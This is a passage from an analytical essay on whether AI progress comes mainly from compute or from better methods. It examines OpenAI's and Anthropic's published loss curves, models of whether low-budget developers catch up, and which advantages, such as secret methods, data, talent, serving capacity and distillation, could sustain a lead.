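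Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold drop comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), tuning (2.5) and better data (8). He picked these numbers to show that his account could fit, so they don't confirm it. The factors other than hardware imply an efficiency gain of about 1.9 times a year. Nanochat is also too small to show much about methods that help mainly at large scale.

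The next table puts the main estimates into the formula for a freeze, with compute growing fivefold a year, as it did between 2010 and 2022.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Share of progress remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 1.3 times | 14% |
| Byrnes, nanochat, all methods | 1.9 times | 29% |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 times | 33% |
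| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 times | 39% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 53% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 59% |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate includes. The low figures leave out data or post-training, and the high ones may include gains that depend on growing compute. Over the whole period, a freeze would probably have removed about half of the progress or more. These rates are for the frontier, and companies behind it can improve faster by copying.

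### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that the models had not been trained on. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. At a loss of 0.90, a typical probability for the right token is about 41%. At 0.76, the level at which OpenAI saw its breakthroughs in mathematics, it is about 47%.

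In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The chart plots losses against dates rather than compute, so it does not show whether the faster fall came from scaling. Raschka takes it as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but he would still like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from using more compute on an old scaling curve and how much from moving to a better curve. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits research and compute together, with automation playing only a part, so the company's explanation does not separate the two either.

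In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter offers a plausible account of how they combined. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use a stock of idle compute in several quick steps. gw treats this as the default explanation until someone offers a better one, and doesn't claim to know that it is true. If it is right, part of the steep fall came from clearing a backlog, and the pace should ease once the backlog is gone.

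The published losses also show how easily a flat stretch can be mistaken for a floor. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and GPT-4.5, with roughly ten times the pretraining compute, had 0.876. If the exponent of 0.155 held for OpenAI's code, these two points would imply a floor of about 0.80, but later models went below that. Better methods may have changed the curve, or the curve for code may always have been shallower, with a lower floor. Mowshowitz adds that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

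Converting the losses into effective compute is unreliable because nobody knows the loss floor. With the same exponent, reducing the loss from 0.904 to 0.76 would take about 17 times the effective compute if the floor were 0.5, and about 2,700 times if it were 0.7.

Measuring loss on code, as OpenAI does, adds another complication, because a developer could lower that loss by training on more code without making the model better at predicting other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one source of future gains. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), raised a similar objection in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he warned that changes in the training recipe or the test format can change the measured result.

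Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies use different code to measure loss, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Microsoft made a direct comparison possible by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, split into the same tokens. Mowshowitz quotes the result as 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model.

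The most useful part of Kaplan's reply lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. oaoage and ITHome give the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models but still scored 12 points below o3. Loss therefore did not reflect most of OpenAI's progress in this period, which came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

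Pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. At the time, though, it was a slower route to improvement than reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The 22-point gain from those methods also took compute, but the compute went to a different kind of learning, which is how a developer would hope to get around a floor on prediction error.

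Pachocki accepts that reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss, according to Mint's *Explained*. He still regards pretraining as the main source of intelligence. In OpenAI's account, most other methods are ways of "harnessing" what a model learned by predicting text. Kaplan's figures are compatible with this view, since the gains from harnessing could shrink until someone builds a better base model, but they show that those gains can keep frontier models improving for a year or more.

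The timing of past accelerations also suggests that methods caused them. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of the four measures show a speedup that came with reasoning models, as both a one-off jump and a faster trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger noted in late 2026 that OpenAI's models had sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. A general rise in chip supply would not easily explain two similar speedups a year apart.

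### Which world the evidence resembles

Kaplan's compute figures further strengthen the case for methods. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and ITHome reports that many of the models below that threshold took far less. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

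If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a frontier model in June 2026 would have taken almost 200 times as much compute as GPT-4. A Claude model under Kaplan's limit took less than five times as much, so compute grew by at most about 1.6 times a year. If methods improved sixfold a year, the formula for a freeze now gives a share of about 80%, up from 53% at the older rate of compute growth. This is a rough comparison between two companies' models, and "most" leaves room for much larger ones. The high public estimates may also have skewed the studies that divide progress between compute and methods. If outsiders overestimated the compute used in recent training runs more than in earlier ones, those studies attributed gains to compute that came from methods.

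By this test, recent progress at Anthropic looks much more algorithm-limited than the progress of the 2010s. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's latest acceleration, which is consistent with this. But the definition of an algorithm-limited world also requires that more compute on known methods yield little, and nobody has shown this. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI credits part of its steep fall in loss in 2026 to investment in compute. Progress can depend mainly on methods simply because they are improving faster than compute is growing, even if extra compute would still help.

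A freeze would also affect work outside the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it to test ideas, generate training data and train large models that teach smaller ones. A company can release a model that took a modest amount of compute to train after using far more to work out how to build it. The 80% assumes that researchers would keep finding ideas at the same rate with a fixed supply of compute for experiments, and that rate is the least certain number in the calculation.

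The two worlds can mix because compute and methods multiply each other's effects. The Transformer was a new idea, but most of its value appeared only after developers scaled it up. Different stages of training can also be in different worlds. OpenAI's base models barely improved between 2023 and 2025 while reinforcement learning advanced quickly, and then pretraining started to improve again. A developer can switch to whichever stage gives the better return, so a plateau in one stage need not slow overall progress.

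## Whether firms with less compute catch up

If returns to compute keep diminishing, a developer that far outspends its rivals should get less and less for the extra money. Its rivals benefit from cheaper chips and can adopt many of its methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that low-budget models, which they call "meek", will therefore end up nearly as good as the best ones. If they are right, a compute moat would weaken even without a ceiling on scaling.

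### The argument for convergence

The argument has four premises:

- All developers face the same scaling law, so the same effective compute gives the same loss.
- Chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, for everyone.
- Better methods multiply the value of that compute by 2.8 each year, also for everyone.
- The leader's spending grows 3.57 times a year, while the follower's stays flat.

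The follower's effective compute then grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year. The leader gets a further factor of 3.57 from spending, which makes about 14 times a year. Both have the same irreducible loss, so it drops out of the difference between them:

gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

C₀ is the compute both start with, and t is the number of years since then. Gundlach and colleagues start with a budget of $1,000, or 10^20 FLOP, which they estimate was state of the art in 2017.

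| Years | Leader's spending | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By then the leader has removed most of the loss that compute can remove, while the follower can still make easy gains. At year 10, even unlimited compute could lower the leader's loss by only another 0.014.

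Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of the peak:

peak time = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so a follower with any fixed budget is furthest behind 3.3 years after that budget was state of the art. (Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* gives roughly five years, which does not match the formula.) The budget does affect how far behind the follower falls. One that stops at $100 million is never more than 0.034 behind in loss, slightly less than the improvement the scaling law predicts from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The timing depends on the exponent, and with Kaplan's 0.057 the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

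Gundlach and colleagues also found that it makes little difference if the leader's spending stops growing after five years. In the worked example, this reduces the gap at year 10 from 0.09 to 0.06. As a lesson for business, Lynch told Murray, "You can think of scale as a short-term strategy."

An ideal judge could detect a gap of 0.01 from about a paragraph of text. This judge sees how much probability each model gave to every token and has to decide which model predicts better. If the judge may be wrong 5% of the time, the number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 at year 10 and 220 at year 20. A human reader would need many more.

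### Cheap models and small models

Most people and firms never train a model, so Gundlach and colleagues also ask what a user can run on a fixed budget per token. They assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates, and that this lets the user run a model nine times as large each year. A model ten times as large normally takes a hundred times as much compute to train. The user therefore catches up much sooner than someone who trains on a fixed budget, and can then run the best model available.

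Early data fit this. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price. The gap between their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was largest in 2023–2024 and then shrank quickly. However, the leading developers also sell small, cheap models, so the comparison shows that buyers can get close to the frontier for little money, not that a firm with little compute can build a model that close to it.

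Model size should be a better guide to training budgets, but the result was inconclusive. The gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or even growing. Gundlach and colleagues point out that models with 7 billion parameters were state of the art around 2023, so their theory predicts that the gap will peak only around 2027. A widening gap before then is consistent with the theory but isn't evidence for it. Size is also a rough proxy for compute because developers often train small models on far more text than the scaling law recommends.

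### Meek and mighty metrics

A year later, all three authors revisited the argument with new colleagues and reached a much more qualified conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether low-budget models catch up depends on how one measures performance. Gundlach and colleagues had defended loss as a measure by suggesting that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls. That relationship is enough to tell which model is ahead, but not how far ahead it is or how much the lead is worth.

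Their definitions start with a performance metric P(C), a smooth function of training compute that never falls as compute grows. Two developers begin with the same compute C₀. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, with both above 1. The metric is meek if, for every such a, b and C₀,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise it is mighty. On a mighty metric the leader's advantage may keep growing or may settle at a constant amount.

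Their simplest theorem is that any metric with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach the same limit and the gap between them must shrink to zero. The theorem covers every test with a maximum score, as well as loss once its sign is reversed. The original argument is therefore a special case of this theorem, and the growth rates affect only how long convergence takes.

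For metrics without an upper limit, the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Provided the metric's growth is reasonably regular, it is meek exactly when

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The logarithm of exponentially growing compute, C, is a straight line, with a slope of ln 14 for the leader and ln 3.92 for the follower, so the gap between them keeps widening. Taking the logarithm again makes the gap constant, at ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92), or about 0.66. A metric equal to log log C would therefore keep that gap permanently, while any metric that grows more slowly is "meek", meaning that the gap shrinks toward zero.

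That bar is extremely low, since raising compute from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP lifts log log C only from 3.8 to 4.5. In practice, almost any useful measure that compute can raise without limit will be mighty. The Epoch Capabilities Index will be if its scores keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, as they have so far. A leader whose spending keeps growing faster than its rivals' would then gain the same number of points on them every year.

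Fogelson and colleagues prove that the same metrics are also meek if compute grows more slowly, as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer. For example, the leader's compute could grow as t^3 and the follower's as t^2.

### Reliability, chess and contests with one winner

Two models can converge on one metric while diverging on another. Suppose that errors shrink in proportion to reducible loss, and that at year 10 of the worked example the follower fails 7.2% of the time on some routine task and the leader 1%. By year 20 their failure rates are 0.87% and 0.017%. The difference in success rates has shrunk from about six percentage points to less than one, so a customer who checks each result has little reason to pay for the better model. But a customer who needs 1,000 such tasks done in a row without a mistake has good reason to pay for it, because the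 leader's model manages this 85% of the time and the follower's almost never does.

Fogelson and colleagues derive this from the scaling law. The chance of getting every token of an answer right is roughly e^(−L×T), where L is the reducible loss and T is the number of tokens. When failures are rare, the failure rate is about L × T, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The success rate is meek because it cannot exceed 100%, while the number of nines in it, as in 99% or 99.9%, is mighty because it has no maximum and rises with the logarithm of compute. The derivation treats each token as an independent chance to fail, although a model can often correct its mistakes.

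Chess engines have competed both against human champions and against each other. Players' strengths can be expressed as numbers of lottery tickets, with each player's chance of winning equal to their share of the tickets. Strength measured this way grows as a power of compute, at least over the range researchers have studied. If a human champion holds one ticket, an engine with 1,000 wins 99.9% of games against the champion, and an engine with 10,000 wins 99.99%. A cheap smartphone is enough to beat the champion, but when the two engines play each other, the stronger one still wins 91% of the time. Draws and perfect play may eventually cap this advantage, and in some games extra compute during play stops helping.

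Contests with one winner fall outside the definitions, because the reward depends on rivals' performance as well as one's own. If a government gives a whole contract to the model with the best score, a lead of 0.01 is worth as much as a lead of 10, and the follower gets nothing however close it comes. When luck affects the outcome, each side's expected reward behaves more like a win rate, so a tiny advantage is worth little.

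Compute may not decide who wins such contests today. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet Anthropic's models were among the leaders the following year. Among firms with huge budgets, release timing and better methods can outweigh a severalfold difference in compute.

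### The same race in time horizons

The time horizon, the longest task that a model completes half the time, is a useful metric with an obvious commercial meaning. If each step of a task has an independent chance ε of a fatal error, the horizon is about 0.69/ε steps, so it is inversely proportional to the error rate. The next table applies this to the $1,000 example. The error rate is again assumed to be proportional to reducible loss, and both models start with a horizon of one hour.

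| Years | Loss gap | Follower's horizon | Leader's horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 2 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 8.3 hours | 60 hours | 7 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 69 hours | 3,600 hours | 52 |

By year 20 the loss gap has almost closed, but the leader's model can take on projects of nearly two working years, while the follower's is limited to projects of under two weeks. The follower's effective compute also falls further behind the leader's, from 4.8 years behind at year 10 to 9.6 years at year 20.

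These ratios are probably too low if past trends continue. The leader's horizon in the table doubles every 20 months, whereas METR found that the actual horizon had doubled about every seven. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar comparison using METR's trend, starting both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and moving the follower along the trend at 55% of the leader's speed. With their figures, the leader's horizon after ten years is about 14,000 hours and the follower's is 67, a ratio of over 200. But on tasks that take people one hour, the difference in success rates peaks at 34 percentage points in late 2026 and drops below 3 by 2033. These estimates, which they call stylised, are not forecasts, but they show that the choice of metric can determine whether the follower seems to catch up.

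### How widely methods spread

The convergence argument holds only if followers benefit from new methods about as much as leaders do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. They estimated how much of each model's MMLU-Pro score came from its training compute, release date, developer and factors specific to that model. Between the first and last thirds of the period, progress shared across the field raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the training compute would have. That is roughly 3.5 times a year, slightly more than the 2.8 in the convergence argument. However, all of the measurable shared gain had occurred by the middle third.

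Developers also differed widely in efficiency. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. A firm with less compute can therefore have better methods than the leader, but developers do not share all their methods.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute and conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to it. Thompson co-wrote this paper and the two on meek models. The findings are compatible, because the convergence argument predicts a period before and around the peak in which compute dominates.

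The 80–90% figure still looks shaky to me. It relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly twenty times what Ord's figures imply. The analysis measures scores in log-odds, which rose by 2.5 between the best early model and GPT-4.5. It attributes a rise of 2.9 to scaling, more than the actual rise, because GPT-4.5 seems inefficient for its supposed size. With the compute Ord's figures imply, the same formula would attribute about 1.9 to scaling. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it is when Mertens and colleagues leave out models with such uncertain estimates. But their analysis excludes reasoning models, which brought much of the progress from late 2024 onwards.

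Even a published method may help the leader more than a follower with less compute, because some methods bring larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports this pattern for the Transformer.

Slower sharing can delay convergence a lot, but the theorem still holds as long as some progress reaches the follower. If methods improve the follower's efficiency by only 1.67 times a year, half the assumed progress on a logarithmic scale, the loss gap peaks at 0.34 instead of 0.20 and is still 0.21 at year 10.

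### How long spending can diverge

The leader in the worked example spends $110 trillion on a single training run in year 20, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Firms' spending will therefore stop diverging at this rate long before the loss gap reaches 0.01.

Anthropic's compute spending is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

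But spending that starts at $40 billion and quadruples every year would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years. Epoch AI estimates that all companies' combined capital spending on AI is only now approaching that amount. One developer could take a larger share of the total for a while, but after that its spending could grow only as fast as the industry's. Fogelson and colleagues accept that the gap in compute may shrink if revenue does not grow fast enough to pay for the compute.

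A follower doesn't necessarily catch up even when spending stops diverging. If the leader keeps ten times the follower's compute and both improve at the same rate, the gap between them stays constant on a metric that rises with the logarithm of compute. The ratio between their time horizons also stays constant, but the difference in hours keeps growing. The two firms converge only on metrics that grow more slowly or have an upper limit.

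The premise that the follower's budget stays flat is also unrealistic for serious competitors. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $58 million at the price in the worked example. Epoch AI gives it 148 points on the Capabilities Index, two fewer than GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and used about eleven times the compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but a firm with much less compute than OpenAI clearly came close to GPT-5's score.

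### How far behind the followers are

A follower with a flat budget should fall almost another half-year behind every year in the worked example. The best open-weight models, which mostly come from Chinese developers with less compute, have fallen behind much more slowly than that. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by an average of three months and 7 points on its index. By May 2026, the gap was four months and 8 points. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months, so the true delay may be a little longer than four months.

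Tests with a maximum score show a similar pattern. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla figures in which closed models led open ones by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025. By mid-2026 the lead was back to 3.3 points, after closed reasoning models had pulled ahead. Scores on a meek metric only have to converge in the long run, and until then the gap can reopen whenever the leader finds something new.

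Time horizons are the harder test for followers, since the theory predicts that the leader's should grow faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, finds that open models' horizons are growing faster. They double every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 for closed models, and are 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which seems unlikely, so the trends should not be extended far. Still, these followers show no sign of the slow growth that the theory predicts for a flat budget. Their budgets are growing, and they can learn from the leaders' models, for instance through distillation.

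The leaders may still have an advantage on longer tasks. The British AI Security Institute tested open models on cybersecurity, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that they trailed frontier models by about four months on short tasks and seven months on simulated attacks with many steps. Fogelson and colleagues would expect a larger gap on longer tasks, but the institute gives the simulated attacks less weight because it ran few of them. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

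The gap is wider for users with limited hardware budgets. The best open models are free to download, but Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a cluster of expensive chips. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone with a gaming computer is the closest example of a user with very little compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

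These delays are all short compared with the decade or two that convergence takes in the worked example. The loss gap in that example takes about nine years to fall to half its peak, so the convergence the theory predicts may come too late to matter for most business decisions. Followers that spend heavily and copy well have stayed within a year of the frontier without that convergence.

### When compute is a lasting moat

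Compute protects a leader for long only if customers keep paying for improvements that more compute can deliver. Work that involves long autonomous projects, very high reliability or direct competition between models meets this condition. A firm that uses AI to trade against other firms' AI may always want the best model, whereas a firm that uses it to sort customer emails will stop paying for improvements once the sorting is good enough. Even when demand continues, the leader has to keep buying more compute than its rivals and prevent them from getting the same results another way. The record so far suggests that preventing this is difficult.

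*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer get more from the same budget. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Large investors can stay ahead because the same efficiency gains improve their models too. At a performance ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so other developers catch up.

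A limit on what known methods can do at any scale would therefore weaken a compute moat the most. Added compute could improve each metric only up to a point, so followers would eventually catch up on all of them. Suppose a leader reaches the limit with ten times a follower's effective compute. If the follower's effective compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.92 a year, it reaches the limit 1.7 years later without spending more. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute takes 3.4 years. Once both firms reached the limit, their models would be equally good, so contests with one winner would no longer favour the firm with the most training compute.

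With diminishing returns alone, whether firms with less compute catch up still depends on which improvements customers value. A shortage of chips or power could even help the leader. If no firm can expand, one that already has ten times as much compute as a rival keeps that advantage. Shared improvements in methods then raise both firms' scores on the Capabilities Index without closing the gap.

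## Which advantages last if scale stops paying

If more training compute stopped producing better models, a leading firm could still have better methods, data or researchers than its rivals, or customers who are reluctant to leave. Most of these advantages would matter more than they do now, because rivals could no longer make up for them with a bigger training run. But each would last only until rivals copied it or found a way around it.

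### Secret methods

If known methods hit a ceiling, new ones become more valuable, and so does keeping them secret. The most valuable secret would be a method that changes the scaling curve, because rivals can match an ordinary compute multiplier by spending more on compute.

Leading firms already treat their methods as a moat. They generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that disclosing the company's own figures hurts it competitively. Anthropic was less open about why its progress had sped up, and redacted much of METR's November report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and that sharing them "risks handing out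 a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons hold only if rivals could use the methods and don't already know them.

In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark quoted by the blog Tech Trenches. He had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Even if his account is accurate, the lead was short enough for a four-month delay to use up much of it.

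A six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much compute if methods improve sixfold a year, but only 1.4 times as much if they improve twofold. Secrecy therefore protects a firm only while it keeps finding new methods.

Older methods reach rivals in several ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip, researchers who change employers, and rivals who work out a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1. Knowing that something works can be enough to make rivals put serious effort into it. Firms also publish some methods deliberately, which helps leaders as well as followers. For example, DeepSeek's techniques for running models efficiently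 have spread to American companies.

### Data and researchers

Better training data gets more out of a fixed amount of compute, so private data should gain value under a ceiling. So should training environments, the simulated tasks and automatic graders that developers use for reinforcement learning. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, leading firms pay a premium for the newest environments, but suppliers often sell them more widely and much more cheaply a few months later. A rival that waits can then get the same training for a tenth of the price.

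Data from a firm's own users is harder to buy, but some services that resell access to Claude in China also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

Research talent also becomes more valuable when progress depends on new ideas, but researchers can leave and take what they know with them. A firm with enough capital can therefore buy part of a rival's advantage in talent. In 2025, Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

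China shows the limits of talent as a moat. Judging by papers at the field's main conference, more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* adds that a growing share of the top researchers who studied in China are staying there. Yet Chinese models still trail American ones, at least partly because Chinese companies have much less compute.

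### Compute for research and for users

A ceiling on training runs would leave another use for a large stock of chips, which is testing ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With equal research labour, a firm with 16 times its rival's experiment compute would make progress 3.5 times as fast. The rival would need almost ten times as much research labour to keep up. These figures depend on assumed exponents, and the advantage would be smaller if researchers could test the next important idea on a few chips. But in this model, capital could remain a moat under a ceiling on scaling returns, because it could fund a faster search for new methods.

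A small firm that found such a method first might still struggle to exploit it. If the method worked best at large scale, the firm would need a large data centre, which takes a year or two to build. Incumbents could use that time to copy the method and run it on chips they already had.

The capacity to serve users also matters more when models are equally good, because customers choose by price, speed and availability. At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had roughly 20–30% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Google and Meta owned about a third, though their AI labs used only part of it. If scaling returns hit a ceiling, companies that own many chips would be in a strong position even if their models were no better than their competitors'.

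Developers with few chips can still gain users by releasing their models' weights, since any cloud company can then run the models for those users. But the cloud company collects most of the payment.

### Customer lock-in

If scaling returns hit a ceiling, customers would have less reason to switch providers, because no rival's model would be much better. They would also have less reason to pay extra for a model that cheaper rivals could match. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that falling prices already make it hard to build customer loyalty. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a fixed level of capability is hard to defend, so firms must keep improving their models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software.

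AI companies differ far more in income than in model quality. The best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, yet China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Lock-in can explain only part of this gap, because most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models for free, many large Western firms hesitate to use Chinese AI, and some customers need the best model available.

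### Distillation

Rivals can bypass several of these moats through distillation, which means training their model on the outputs of a stronger one. They don't need to know how the stronger model was trained, because its answers reflect its developer's secret methods and private data. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months.

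Distillation works well because the leader has already used the compute needed to find good solutions. According to Hindustan Times, American developers now use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model may make many failed attempts before it finds a good solution. A distiller can train on that solution directly. DeepSeek raised one small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% with 800,000 examples written by its own best model.

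On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that China denies extracting capabilities this way. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai had already described distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. American companies use it on their own models, but their terms of service forbid using it to build a competitor.

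Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying and releasing better than independent work. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

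The most useful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as summarised by ChinaTalk. American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which IFP thinks should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than this in total, because they also benefit from cheaper data, leaked ideas and stolen secrets.

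A constant ratio between leaders' and followers' effective compute would also produce a steady lag, so the lag is weaker evidence for distillation than it looks. IFP's estimate does not depend on the lag being steady, but it relies on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps.

Distillation may not be enough to take the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could close the gap but would make it hard to go further. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. At a ceiling, this drawback of distillation would matter much less, since a follower that copied all of the leader's abilities would have caught up.

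American companies are now trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and they may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. Rivals can still reach Claude through resellers, and hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the steps it takes on a customer's computer. CNAS, another Washington think tank, points out that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of models they have already distilled (CNAS, 2026).

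### How fast followers catch up

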